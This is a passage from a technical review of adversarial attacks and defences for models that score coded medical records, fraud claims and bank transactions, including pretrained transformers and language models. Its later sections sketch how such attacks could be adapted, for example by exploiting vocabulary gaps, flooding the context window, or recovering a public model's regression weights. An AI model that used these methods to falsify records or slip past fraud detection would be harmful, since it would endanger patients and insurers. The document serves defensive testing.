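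In the 2021 preprint, Ye and colleagues recommended building risk models from transformers. They noted that MedAttacker's success rate against SAnD was below 5% on heart failure and dementia, while its success rate against RETAIN was 8.98% on heart failure and 14.68% on dementia. They argued that errors can accumulate from visit to visit in a recurrent network, but less so in a transformer. The conference version leaves out this recommendation.

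The kidney disease results contradict this, because attacks succeeded more often against SAnD than against RETAIN. MedAttacker succeeded on 12.93% of those patients against SAnD and 8.84% against RETAIN. The gap was larger for PWWS, at 14.18% and 9.13%. Even random edits changed more of SAnD's predictions (32) than RETAIN's (10), so many of SAnD's scores may have been close to the threshold.

HiTANet is a bigger problem for the advice, because it also contains a transformer. *HiTANet* (Luo, Ye and colleagues, 2020) describes the model's first stage as a time-aware transformer that adds time information to each visit and weights the visits. A second stage weights the time steps with another attention mechanism. *Recent Advances in Predictive Modeling with Electronic Health Records* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) classes HiTANet as transformer-based and RETAIN as recurrent. The experiment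 therefore included two targets with transformers, and one of them was the easiest to attack on every dataset.

All six attacks that used the target's scores, including those adapted from text, succeeded most often against HiTANet on all three datasets. Ye and colleagues attribute MedAttacker's lead over other attacks on HiTANet to the way it chooses visits, which may pick out those that matter most to the network's use of time. That might explain the lead, but it does not explain why simpler attacks also succeeded most often against HiTANet.

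Differences in accuracy could have produced the pattern, since a more accurate model has more correct predictions that an attack can overturn. *MedDiffusion* (2023), a paper on improving risk models with synthetic data, allows a rough check. Its kidney disease dataset has the same numbers of positive patients, negative patients and distinct codes. The paper reports F1, which combines precision and recall, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the true labels beyond chance. A quarter of the patients are positive, so F1 and kappa together give an approximate accuracy for each model.

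| Target | F1 | Implied accuracy | MedAttacker's successes, share of all patients | Estimated share of correct predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiTANet | 68.85 | 83% | 21.89% | 26% |
| SAnD | 60.23 | 75% | 12.93% | 17% |
| RETAIN | 57.25 | 80% | 8.84% | 11% |

The order stays the same, so accuracy does not explain why HiTANet was more vulnerable. The estimates are only approximate because they come from separately trained copies of the models, which may also have used longer histories. They still suggest that the most accurate model was also the easiest to attack.

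Three target models are too few to judge an architecture. They differ in whether they use a transformer, but also in how they represent time and group codes into visits. A better test would replace only the part of the network that combines the visits and keep the rest fixed. It would also train each version several times, because two training runs of the same network can differ in how many predictions lie near the threshold.

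### How SurvAttack changes a patient's place in the queue

SurvAttack, by Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues, attacks models that predict the time until an event. The event was acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The data covered 77,809 patients at a university medical centre between 2009 and 2021. Patients averaged about 66 codes over five visits, and 84% were censored, meaning their data ended before any kidney injury was observed.

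SurvAttack can remove, add or replace codes. Any code it adds or substitutes must have the same parent as the original code in the ICD or ATC hierarchy. The share of patients with the original code who also have the new one must also exceed a threshold, which the experiments set at 0.75. This second rule is meant to exclude pairs such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes.

The co-occurrence rule makes more sense for additions than for replacements. If at least three-quarters of patients with code A also have code B, adding B to a record that contains A makes the record more typical. But the two codes usually appear together because they record different things, so replacing A with B loses information. Codes that a coder might use interchangeably, such as 401.9 and 401.1, may seldom occur together for that reason, in which case the rule would reject a fairly harmless replacement.

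SurvAttack scores each possible removal and addition by

h = ΔF × e^(λ × SI)

where ΔF is the change in predicted survival time, SI is the similarity between the original and altered records, and λ sets how much similarity counts. Suppose one edit raises the predicted time by 0.6 with a similarity of 0.95, and another raises it by 0.5 with a similarity of 0.99. With λ = 1, the first ranks higher. With λ = 10, the second does, because its score is about 24% larger.

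The attack then works through the ranked edits. It keeps an edit if the prediction moves in the desired direction, and when it reaches a proposed removal, it also tests a replacement. It stops when the predicted time reaches a target value, the similarity would fall below 0.90, or no edits remain. To shorten the predicted time, it reverses the ranking. The attack takes about 18 seconds per patient.

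SurvAttack sets no fixed limit on the number of edits, and its minimum similarity can permit many. In one example, it made 11 edits to a record of 44 codes, replacing four, adding five and removing two. MedAttacker would have had to stop after five edits. The similarity was still 0.96, well above the minimum, but the predicted time fell from 6.03 to 4.32, further from the true time of 6.86.

The encoder that produced the similarity of 0.96 learned from a survival task, so it may ignore differences that matter to a doctor, and the figure does not measure how alike a doctor would consider the two records. An error in the paper's example also makes the co-occurrence rule harder to check. SurvAttack replaced one class of sedatives, N05CA, with another, N05CD, but the paper gives the co-occurrence figure for C09DA and C09DX, which are blood pressure drugs.

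### Why the concordance index fell so far

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues attacked the records of 3,549 patients. Of these, 565 had an observed kidney injury and 2,984 were censored. The table gives the concordance index, the share of patient pairs ranked correctly, for each of the four survival models they tested.

| Target | All patients: before | All patients: random edits | All patients: SurvAttack | Observed patients only: before | Observed patients only: SurvAttack |
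|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| DeepSurv | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| N-MTLR | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| DeepHit | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The paper's column headings for N-MTLR and DeepHit appear to be in the wrong order. The values above follow the order used for the other two models, which also matches the fall of 56.47 percentage points given for N-MTLR in the paper's text.

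After the attack, DeepSurv ranked about 94% of pairs in the wrong order. This result looks far more damaging than MedAttacker's partly because the two measures are very different. A small change in a predicted time can reverse a patient's order relative to hundreds of others without crossing any threshold. The attack also altered both sides of the comparison by moving some patients up the ranking and others down.

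SurvAttack uses patients' true outcomes to decide which way to move their predicted times. It first shortens the predicted times of censored patients as far as it can, then moves those of observed patients above them. The model should predict an earlier injury for the patient who had one, so this reverses the correct order in most pairs. Pairs with one observed and one censored patient can make up as much as 91% of the comparisons in this dataset.

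The attack then uses the true survival times to rank the observed patients in the wrong order. Suppose three patients had kidney injuries at times 2, 5 and 9, and the highest predicted time among the censored patients is 3. Starting with the patient at time 9, the attack can set the predictions to 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, which reverses their order. The paper says that the attack processes patients in ascending order of survival time, but that would give the patient at time 2 the lowest prediction and leave every pair correctly ranked, so the direction is worth checking when reimplementing SurvAttack.

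An attacker would not normally know these outcomes when the model makes its predictions. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues answer that the attacker might know which patients are more urgent, perhaps from a doctor's early judgement. They compare this situation to the case where all the patients are observed, in which the concordance index fell much less, for example from 0.55 to 0.41 for DeepSurv. The models also ranked these patients only slightly better than chance before the attack, so there was little correct ranking to disrupt.

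The effect of random edits depended heavily on which patients' records were changed. Editing only observed patients lowered DeepSurv's concordance index from 0.69 to 0.45, while editing only censored patients raised it to 0.78. The other three models changed in the same directions. Random edits apparently tended to lengthen the predicted survival time, so an attacker could do considerable damage with them just by choosing the right patients.

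SurvAttack was still much stronger than random edits, and it usually beat the attacks adapted from text. One exception was a version of TextBugger, which first finds the most important sentences and then the most important words within them. It lowered N-MTLR's concordance index to 0.01, while SurvAttack lowered it to 0.06. The experiments included no gradient attack, so they do not show whether white-box access would have made the survival models easier to fool.

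For a hospital, a more useful test would alter one patient's record at a time and leave the others unchanged. The tester could then report how many places that patient moves in the queue, with moves up and moves down reported separately. This test doesn't require knowing the other patients' outcomes, and it matches the case where someone falsifies a single record.

### Which codes and visits the attacks altered

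SurvAttack added code 410, acute myocardial infarction (a heart attack), more often than any other diagnosis, in 12.4% of attacks. The second most common addition was 411, other acute forms of ischaemic heart disease, at 9.5%. It also often altered codes for diseases of the kidneys and urinary system. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues interpret these patterns as showing which diagnoses affect survival models' predictions, and they cite research in which patients with a heart attack had 2.6 times the usual risk of acute kidney injury.

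That research makes it harder to treat the changed predictions as errors. If someone adds a heart attack to a record and the model then predicts an earlier kidney injury, the model is using a real risk factor. It would be more worrying if the same addition made the model predict a later injury. The published frequencies combine attacks that shorten the predicted time with those that lengthen it, so a tester would need to count the two separately to distinguish these cases.

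Removals were spread more evenly. The most common was code 780 (general symptoms), at 3.1%, followed by 401 (hypertension), at 2.6%. The paper also lists 427 as heart failure, but in ICD-9 that code covers heart rhythm disorders, and heart failure is 428. The mistake matters because the argument depends on how each code relates to kidney injury.

Among drugs, the most common addition was N02AJ, opioids combined with other painkillers, at 9%. The paper reports that respiratory drugs were the most frequently altered group, although no respiratory drug is among the five most common codes for any type of edit. A group with many codes can have the most edits in total even if none of its codes ranks high individually. Common codes can also be removed more often because they appear in more records, so a fair ranking would divide the number of edits to each code by the number of records that contain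 it.

The figures for visits need the same correction, because the last visit may contain more codes than earlier ones. It received 63% of SurvAttack's additions, 52% of its removals and 55% of its replacements. Recent information is also often more important for predicting acute illness, and Sun and colleagues found a similar concentration in their attacks on vital signs and laboratory results.

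In the example with 11 edits, the last visit had 34 of the 44 codes and received seven of the edits, or about one for every five codes. The earlier visits received four edits among ten codes, so SurvAttack altered this patient's last visit less often relative to its size. One record is not enough to draw a conclusion about the whole dataset, but the published percentages alone do not show that the models rely too heavily on recent visits.

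To judge whether such reliance is justified, a tester could compare real patients who had a heart attack code in their last visit with otherwise similar patients who did not, and measure how much sooner kidney injury occurred in the first group. If adding code 410 shortens the model's predicted time by about the same amount, the model is probably responding to a real difference in risk. If the prediction changes several times as much, or in the opposite direction, the tester has found a weakness that the attack frequencies alone could not show.

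## Testing detectors and hardened classifiers

A hospital or insurer can retrain its classifier to resist altered records, or it can add a detector that flags them before the classifier scores them. Researchers have tried both on the insurance data and tested other defences on vital signs, bank transactions and text. Most of these tests used attacks that were designed without considering the defence, so they show only how well the defence stops an attacker who doesn't know about it.

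### Retraining on altered records

Adversarial training means retraining a classifier on altered records that carry their correct labels. In *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers*, the DILMA group retrained its fraud classifier with 5,000 altered records, about 1.6% of the enlarged training set. The group also trained a GRU network as a detector, using 10,000 original and altered records.

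| Attack | NAD before retraining | NAD after retraining | Detector's ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| DeepFool | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| FGSM | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| DILMA | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| DILMA with sampling | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| SamplingFool | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.52 |

At 1.91 edits per record, HotFlip changed roughly 40% of predictions before the retraining and 6% afterwards. DILMA's scores hardly changed, and the group concludes that DILMA resists adversarial training. The insurance data support this only weakly. DILMA's NAD of 0.06 had little room to fall, and rounding could hide a drop from 0.064 to 0.056. DILMA also replaced most of the codes in a typical bill, so a changed prediction may be reasonable.

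The bank data on customers' gender are better evidence. Retraining reduced the NAD of DILMA with sampling only from 0.83 to 0.82 there, while HotFlip's fell from 0.97 to 0.10. HotFlip tends to insert the same few influential entries, which a classifier can learn to discount. Entries sampled from a language model look more like ordinary ones, so the classifier has less of a pattern to learn.

Before the customer-age classifier was retrained, HotFlip's edits lowered the probability it gave to the true age group by 0.20 on average. After retraining, the same kind of edit raised that probability by 0.17. The classifier had probably learned to treat HotFlip's insertions as a clue to the original class, which would not help against an attacker who chose different insertions.

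### Attacking the retrained classifier again

The appendix gives one edit distance for each attack, with a note that it is the same before and after retraining. If the group had rerun every attack on the retrained classifier, the average distances would almost certainly have changed. The group probably scored the same altered records twice, or prepared new ones on a substitute model that had not changed. The published code should show which, and is worth checking before relying on these figures.

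In either case, the attacks were not adapted to the defence. Suppose retraining teaches the classifier to ignore one rare treatment that HotFlip had been inserting. The old altered records would no longer fool the classifier, but a new run of HotFlip would rank the other 2,204 treatments by the new gradients and might find one that works just as well. A fair test therefore attacks the retrained classifier from scratch, on records that were not used in the retraining. To test an outsider's attack, the tester also needs a new substitute that imitates the retrained classifier.

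Standard adversarial training includes this response in the training itself. Kireev and colleagues write it as

min over θ of the average of [ max L(f_θ(x′), y) ], with c(x, x′) ≤ ε

where θ stands for the classifier's weights and the maximum is over every altered record x′ that the attacker can afford. Each training step needs new attacks on the current classifier. The graph search that Kireev and colleagues use for evaluation takes 1 to 10 seconds per example, so a single pass through 100,000 examples would take between 28 hours and 12 days. They train with a faster approximation for this reason.

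The DILMA paper does not report how accurate the classifier was on unaltered records after retraining. NAD may have fallen because retraining made the classifier more likely to label any bill honest. A classifier that labels every bill honest is immune to every attack, and it still looks accurate because fraud is so rare. If the 5,000 altered records had the natural share of fraud, about 4,925 of them were honest. The classifier could have learned from these that bills with odd codes are honest, which would let a dishonest provider hide fraud by adding an odd code. Testers should compare both the fraud detection rate and the overall accuracy before and after retraining.

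### Detecting altered records

The DILMA paper also claims that its attacks are hard to detect, with ROC AUC values only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is roughly true of DILMA with sampling on the age data, where the detector reached 0.57. It is not true on the insurance data, where every version of DILMA replaced so many codes that the detector reached 0.97 to 0.98.

Only SamplingFool escaped detection on the insurance data. It changed about 1% of predictions, but these could all be hidden frauds, so a tester should score the detector on those records in particular.

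A detector with a ROC AUC of 0.99 may still be impractical when altered records are rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 claims contain an attack, and the detector catches nine while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1 in 100 of its warnings would be right. A tester should set a false-alarm rate that staff can handle, then report the share of altered records that both get past the detector and change the classifier's prediction.

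An attacker who knows about the detector can also try to fool it. DILMA's loss could include a third term, −log(1 − D(x′)), where D(x′) is a substitute detector's estimate of the probability that the record x′ has been altered. The attack might then need more edits or change fewer predictions, and the size of this weakening of the attack would measure how much the detector helps. The group did not run this test.

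### Detectors built for patient data

A detector can also learn only from genuine records and flag anything unusual, so it needs no examples of attacks. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *RADAR*, did this for the vital signs and laboratory results in MIMIC-III. They trained an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct the records of genuine patients. RADAR flags a record if any one of three measures exceeds its threshold:

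- the difference between the record and its reconstruction
- the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two
- the classifier's uncertainty about the reconstruction

RADAR detected more than 90% of altered records in an experiment on predicting deaths. When it flags a record, it can also pass its reconstruction of that record to the classifier in place of the original.

Using the three measures together produces more false alarms than using any one alone. Wang and colleagues give the example of a threshold that lets 95% of genuine records through. If the three measures were independent, 0.95³, or 86%, of genuine records would pass all of them, and one in seven would trigger an alarm. The true false-alarm rate is between 5% and 15%, depending on how much the alarms overlap.

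They also designed a stronger attack intended to make altered records follow the same distribution as genuine ones. The added term is the density of the original record under a normal distribution centred on the altered record. This density depends only on the squared distance between the two records, so the term keeps the altered record close to the original but does not compare it with other patients' records. An attack that made this comparison might be harder to detect.

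RADAR would need changes to work on codes. It could measure reconstruction error as the number of codes its autoencoder fails to reproduce, but CASCADA's decoder often failed to copy even short insurance records. A detector with the same weakness would flag many genuine records, especially those of patients with rare diseases.

Watson and Al Moubayed, in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, looked for signs of an attack in SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a classifier's prediction. The LAVA attack had lowered the RETAIN classifier's accuracy from 81% to 43% on MIMIC-III and from 73% to 44% on Henan-Renmin, a dataset of examinations and clinical tests. A small network trained on the SHAP values of original and altered records told the two apart with 77% accuracy on MIMIC-III and 81% on Henan-Renmin.

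An accuracy of 77% is too low for routine use. If the error rate were the same for genuine and adversarial records, the detector would wrongly flag 23 of every 100 genuine records. The "attack-agnostic" claim depends on a different design, an autoencoder trained only on genuine SHAP values. Watson and Al Moubayed used chest X-rays to test whether this design transferred to another attack.

More recent studies select the patients used to train detectors more carefully. *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) bases its defences on risk profiles, and *ROAST* (2026) uses such profiles to select patients for training anomaly detectors, for applications including blood glucose and mortality prediction. *ROAST* covers precision as well as recall and examines whether the selection still works against other attacks, which earlier studies often left out.

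The baseline detectors, which are trained only on genuine data, are probably less precise than sensibly configured ones would be. They use the same settings as the hardened detectors, which assume that half the data are anomalies because half the hardened detectors' training examples are altered. With these settings, a nearest-neighbour detector trained only on genuine data treats about half of its normal training examples as anomalies.

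### Attacks that change only the explanation

Explanations can themselves be a target. Razmi, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models Using Electronic Health Records*, altered vital signs and laboratory results so that RETAIN's prediction stayed the same but its stated reasons changed. A doctor who checked the prediction would see the wrong measurements listed as important. The attack minimises

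α‖Φ(X̃) − ω†‖ + γ‖X̃ − X‖₁ + β × (penalty for changing the prediction)

Here Φ(X̃) is the explanation for the altered record and ω† is the explanation the attacker wants, such as another patient's. The middle term keeps the changes few and small. If a step changes the prediction, the attack halves α and doubles β until the original prediction returns.

RADAR detected 100% of ordinary attacks on RETAIN but far fewer of those designed to preserve the classifier's output, which two of RADAR's three measures depend on. The version hardest to detect also kept the prediction confident, because records near the decision boundary tend to be easier to detect.

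As a defence, Razmi and colleagues passed each record through an autoencoder and explained the reconstruction instead of the record itself. On 100 samples, this restored the original explanations better than SmoothGrad, which averages the explanations of many noisy copies. But the attack was not designed to counter the autoencoder. An attacker could include it in the gradient calculation, since it is a neural network like the classifier. The autoencoder may also replace an unusual patient's real explanation with a more typical one, so its effect on unaltered records needs testing too.

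### Making similar codes interchangeable

A classifier's output cannot change when an edit swaps one code for another that the classifier represents identically. Kireev and colleagues apply this idea to decision trees, which lack the gradients that ordinary adversarial training needs. They first train a neural network so that its embeddings are robust to changes within the attacker's budget. They then merge embeddings that are very close together and train the trees on the result. Merging is necessary because a tree can separate two embeddings that differ even slightly.

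Kireev and colleagues tested robust embeddings on financial data with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest cases. On one set of card transactions, an attacker with a budget of $10 could buy a new email address or disguise the device used, but could not afford a stolen card, which cost at least $20. The attack lowered the accuracy of an ordinary tree ensemble from 81.2% to 53.9%. With robust embeddings, accuracy was 79.3% before the attack and 78.5% after it. The embeddings reduced accuracy without an attack more on applications for bank accounts, from 74.1% to 68.1%. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that even a small drop in accuracy can cost some businesses more than the attacks would.

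A simpler defense for medical codes is to give the classifier only the clinical category of each diagnosis, so that replacing a code with another from the same category has no effect. MedAttacker makes only such replacements, so all of them would fail, even without adversarial training. But the classifier would also lose any useful detail within a category, such as the difference between type 1 and type 2 diabetes if they share one. A tester can measure how much this reduces accuracy by training the same classifier once on codes and once on categories, then comparing the two on unaltered records.

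### Certificates and stronger searches

Category codes provide a certificate, a proof that no permitted edit can change a prediction. A failed attack shows only that one search found no such edit. Bag-of-codes logistic regression is also easy to certify against replacements. Suppose a patient's log-odds are 2.0 above the threshold, and the five most damaging replacements lower them by 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The total reduction is 1.7, so no set of five replacements can change the prediction.

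Recurrent networks and transformers need a different approach. One option is to divide the visits into 11 groups by date, classify each group separately and take a majority vote. An edit to one code affects only one group. If the vote is 9 to 2, an attacker has to change four votes to change the result, so the prediction is safe from any three edits. A provider who can alter only one visit can change only one vote, however many codes they edit. But each classification uses only about an eleventh of the patient's history, which could lower accuracy a lot.

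As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a robustness certificate for edits to coded medical records. *Towards the Robustness of Deep Learning Systems Against Adversarial Examples*, an Emory University thesis that also covers RADAR, discusses certified robustness to word substitution, the nearest equivalent in text.

Without a certificate, a tester needs the strongest search available. Some defences only make the gradients uninformative, which stops HotFlip, but the damaging edits still work. Orsini and colleagues avoid this problem with the black-box searches in AdvCat. For a record of 160 codes with ten candidates each, their formulas give 48,620 queries for five rounds of the full greedy search and 1,605 for the bandit search.

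The bandit search takes less computation, but it can make a classifier look safer than it is. Orsini and colleagues attacked a fake-news detector on short political statements, changing up to 10% of the words. The bandit search reduced the detector's accuracy to 33%, while a greedy search over random subsets reduced it to 16%. If a hospital's classifier responded the same way, testing it with only the bandit search would overestimate its accuracy under attack by about a factor of two.

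### A competition on bank transactions

The most realistic test of attacks against defences comes from banking. In *Designing an attack-defense game*, Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023) ran a competition in which participants attacked models that predict which customers will default on a loan. Each customer had at least 300 transactions, and an attack could change ten of them. Participants first attacked a GRU network to which they had full access, and the best attack lowered its ROC AUC to about 0.25. The leading teams then attacked each other's hidden models, which lowered ROC AUC by only about 0.05 on average.

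Zaytsev and colleagues later tested attacks and defences against each other more systematically. The table gives some of the ROC AUC values. Gradient boosting is an ensemble of decision trees, here trained on totals such as the amount spent at each type of shop.

| Classifier | No attack | Ten random changes | Gradient attack prepared on the neural network | Search attack prepared on the boosting model |
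|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Same network, averaged over random subsets | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Boosting ensemble with a filter | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

The attacks were highly effective against the model they were prepared on but barely worked against a different one. Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that hiding the model is the most effective defence. But this works only while the model stays secret, and participants took about two weeks to break the neural network once they had it. Attackers also couldn't query the hidden models during an attack, so the result is little evidence of how well hiding a model protects it from someone who can request thousands of scores.

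The best defence in the table uses a second classifier to remove suspicious transactions before the ensemble makes its prediction. The developers trained this filter on examples from some of the attacks, and none of the attacks in the comparison was designed against the filtered ensemble. The defence's score of 0.72 is therefore an optimistic estimate of how well it would do against an attacker who knew about the filter.

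A filter is also riskier on medical claims than on transaction records. Removing ten of 300 transactions discards little information, but removing one code from a bill of six discards a sixth of the bill, and that code might be the false entry that would have exposed the fraud.

Averaging over random subsets is easier to adapt to medical records. The network's average prediction over nine random samples, each with 90% of the transactions, was slightly more accurate than a single prediction, even without an attack. A hospital could average predictions over different orders of the codes within each visit, since that order is irrelevant to the classification. The competition's test of this defence was limited because the only attack prepared on the averaged network used gradients and rounding, and a direct search might have been more effective.

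Zaytsev and colleagues write that the filter, unlike other methods they tried, does not reduce accuracy on unaltered data. This holds for the loan data, but on a second dataset, about customers leaving a bank, the filtered ensemble had a ROC AUC of 0.799, compared with 0.823 for plain gradient boosting. They also tried a model that was immune by design because it used only features an attacker could not change. Its ROC AUC on the loan data was 0.69 on one half of the test set and 0.63 on the other, compared with 0.74 and 0.73 for plain gradient boosting. An insurer that ignored every code a provider can choose would probably lose far more accuracy.

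### Controls outside the classifier

Some controls, such as random audits, work even if an attacker can easily fool the classifier. The insurer selects claims at random and compares their codes with the clinical notes or asks patients what treatment they received. If it audits 2% of claims, a provider that files 100 false ones has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of having at least one audited. The provider cannot change that chance by choosing different codes, because the selection does not depend on the classifier's score. Random audits also find fraud that the classifier missed, which gives the insurer better labels for retraining and an estimate of how much fraud goes undetected.

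Audits of claims won't stop an intruder or employee who alters records inside a hospital. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* proposes detecting such misuse from unusual behaviour in the logs of who opens which records. Firewalls and access rules often miss it because the person has valid credentials. A hospital can also keep a protected copy of each entry as the clinician signed it, and compare the record with that copy before the classifier reads it. This would reveal any later change to a code, including one that no detector would find suspicious, but not a code that was false when the clinician entered it.

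## Testing pretrained transformers and language models that read records

Published attacks on medical records have mostly targeted models trained from scratch on a single prediction task. Many newer classifiers start from a model pretrained to predict hidden or upcoming entries in millions of records, or words in general text. A hospital then trains a small output layer for its own task or briefly fine-tunes the model.

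Six searches of the preprint server arXiv in October 2026 found no gradient or language-model attack on a pretrained model of coded records. The searches used the model names CLMBR, BEHRT and Med-BERT, and terms for gradient attacks, backdoors, coding noise and records written as text. They did not cover PubMed or the names of other models, so they may have missed one. Predictions of how the older attacks would perform on these models are therefore based mostly on the models' designs.

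### Code tokens and text descriptions

CLMBR-T-base, a transformer trained on Stanford patient records, reads each code as one token. *EHRSHOT* (2023) describes the model's input layer as a standard embedding table with 65,536 rows. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2025) counts only 26,249 unique codes, perhaps because other rows combine a code with a value.

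Two later studies also use tokens for coded events. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained eight models on records from a children's hospital in Toronto and tested them on 74 prediction tasks. In *Foundation models for electronic health records*, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model on hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, to predict outcomes such as death and admission to intensive care.

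The other design replaces each code with its official description, so that a general language model can read the record. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026) call their version tEHR. They write out each event with any measured value and the time since the previous event. They trained Mistral-7B further on these texts and then fine-tuned it to predict death or readmission. Hegselmann and colleagues left their language model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, unchanged in their main experiments. They gave it a list of descriptions and trained a logistic regression on the vector it returned.

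| Model | Input | Parameters | Pretraining data | Longest input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLMBR-T-base | One token per code | 141 million | 2.57 million patients | 496 tokens |
| Guo and colleagues | Code and value in one token or separate tokens | 132–170 million | 2.03 million patients | 32,768 tokens |
| Burkhart and colleagues | Separate tokens for a test and its value | 1 billion | 289,677 hospital stays | 1,024 tokens for the first 24 hours |
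| tEHR | Text | 7 billion | General text, then 291,702 patients | 16,000 text tokens |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Text | 8 billion | General text only | 8,192 text tokens |

The text models are not always more accurate. tEHR had a ROC AUC of 0.887 for predicting deaths in intensive care, compared with 0.861 for a fine-tuned CLMBR-T. On the 15 EHRSHOT tasks, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and CLMBR-T both scored 0.769, and boosted decision trees trained on code counts reached 0.777. A hospital with plenty of labelled records might therefore lose little accuracy by using the trees, which take far fewer resources to test.

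### Gradient replacement on code tokens

HotFlip should work in principle on any model with one embedding per code. A full CLMBR-T input has about 13 million possible single replacements (496 positions times 26,248 other codes), and HotFlip could rank them all with one forward and one backward pass. How well that ranking would predict actual changes in a deep transformer's score is unknown.

Added codes are harder to rank if the model numbers its tokens in order, because inserting a code shifts the position of every later token. Guo and colleagues found that models did better when they used the patient's age in days as the position. In those models, adding a code leaves all other positions unchanged.

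Guo and colleagues' models also use the vector at the last event to represent the whole patient. The order of codes within a visit is often arbitrary, so which event comes last may be arbitrary too. Before any attack, a tester could shuffle the codes within each day and count how many predictions change.

Attacks also need to keep each laboratory test paired with its value. Burkhart and colleagues write each result as a token for the test followed by a token for the decile of its value, so an attack that put a drug token after a test token would create an impossible record. Predictions varied widely when they cut sequences short, which they attribute partly to cuts that separated a test from its value. An attack that broke such pairs could succeed often without showing anything about real records.

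Guo and colleagues compared this format with joint tokens, in which "glucose, third decile" is a single entry. Joint tokens gave better predictions on 73 of the 74 tasks. Replacing a high glucose result with a low creatinine result takes one edit with joint tokens and two with separate ones, so a five-edit limit would allow different changes in the two designs.

The timing of a prediction can rule out some attacks. Burkhart and colleagues left out ICD codes because coders finalise them only after discharge. If a model makes its prediction on a patient's first day in hospital, an attacker could alter diagnosis codes from earlier stays but not from the current one.

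### Codes outside the vocabulary and events outside the window

A fixed vocabulary may allow an attack that needs no gradient. When Gupta and colleagues ran CLMBR-T on MIMIC-IV, they could map only 79.4% of events to its vocabulary and omitted the rest. If two codes fit a patient equally well but the vocabulary contains only one, an attacker could choose the other, which would remove the diagnosis from the model's input but leave it in the patient's record. This would be an unusually clear adversarial example because the correct answer would stay the same.

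The gaps can be much larger. Hegselmann and colleagues could map only 16% of the codes in UK Biobank, a British research database, to CLMBR-T's vocabulary, and the mapped codes covered 25% of the events. In Guo and colleagues' models, 69.8% of MIMIC events fell outside the vocabulary learned at the children's hospital. None of these studies tested attacks that deliberately use the gaps. A tester could do so by allowing unmapped codes as replacements, provided that clinicians accept them as equivalent to the codes they replace.

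An attacker who can only add codes may still be able to remove old ones from the input. CLMBR-T accepts 496 tokens, and Gupta and colleagues kept the most recent events. If a record already fills the window, adding 20 codes to the current claim pushes out the 20 oldest events. The edit distance would include the 20 additions but not the 20 deletions.

The effect may be small if old events matter little. Qwen3-Embedding-8B performed best with 4,096 text tokens rather than 8,192, and with one year of history rather than more. But these results are averages, and some patients' only record of a serious illness may be many years old.

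### Replacing a whole description

When a model reads records as text, a valid edit has to replace one complete description with another. Gupta and colleagues measured a median of 7.41 text tokens per event, including values and times. HotFlip could replace one of these tokens, but the result usually wouldn't match any code. The attacker also can't introduce typing errors like those in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, because the descriptions come from a lookup table, and editing that table would be a different threat.

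If two descriptions have the same number of tokens, the HotFlip estimate extends naturally to

gain ≈ Σₖ (e_bₖ − e_aₖ) · ∇Lₖ

where k runs over the tokens of the description. The official names of 401.9 and 401.1 are "Unspecified essential hypertension" and "Benign essential hypertension", so the terms for the shared words would be zero. Descriptions of different lengths shift all the later text, which makes the estimate less trustworthy. The gradient would then be more useful for choosing which events to change, with each candidate description tested by running the model.

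Gupta and colleagues measured 301 milliseconds per prediction with tEHR and 4 milliseconds with the fine-tuned CLMBR-T on one graphics processor. At those speeds, a greedy search of 7,900 queries would take about 40 minutes per patient with tEHR and 32 seconds with CLMBR-T. With tEHR, testing ten candidates at each of 20 places chosen by gradient would take about a minute per edit. Processing records in batches would reduce all these times.

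The way the text is prepared also changes the effect of an edit. Hegselmann and colleagues keep only the latest occurrence of each code. In the invented record at the start, hypertension (401.9) appears at visits 1, 3 and 4. Replacing it with 401.1 at visit 4 would add a diagnosis to the text the model reads instead of replacing one, because 401.9 would still be listed from visit 3. Removing 401.9 completely would take three edits.

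A public language model could also make an outsider's task easier. Anyone can download Qwen3-Embedding-8B, so an attacker who knew the prompt and text format could compute the same patient vectors as the hospital and would need to imitate only the logistic regression. For a vector of 768 numbers, the size that Guo and colleagues use, 769 exact scores would normally be enough to solve for the regression's weights and intercept. Rounded scores would require more queries. A privately fine-tuned model such as tEHR would not have this weakness.

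### Similarity between related codes

If a model gives related codes similar embeddings, swapping one for another should have less effect. Thukral and colleagues tried two ways of adding the ICD hierarchy to a model. Their transformer adds embeddings for a code's prefixes to the code's own embedding. In a swap between S72.001A and S72.002A, the embeddings for S, S7 and S72 stay the same. A swap to another chapter changes all of them, so it could move the input further.

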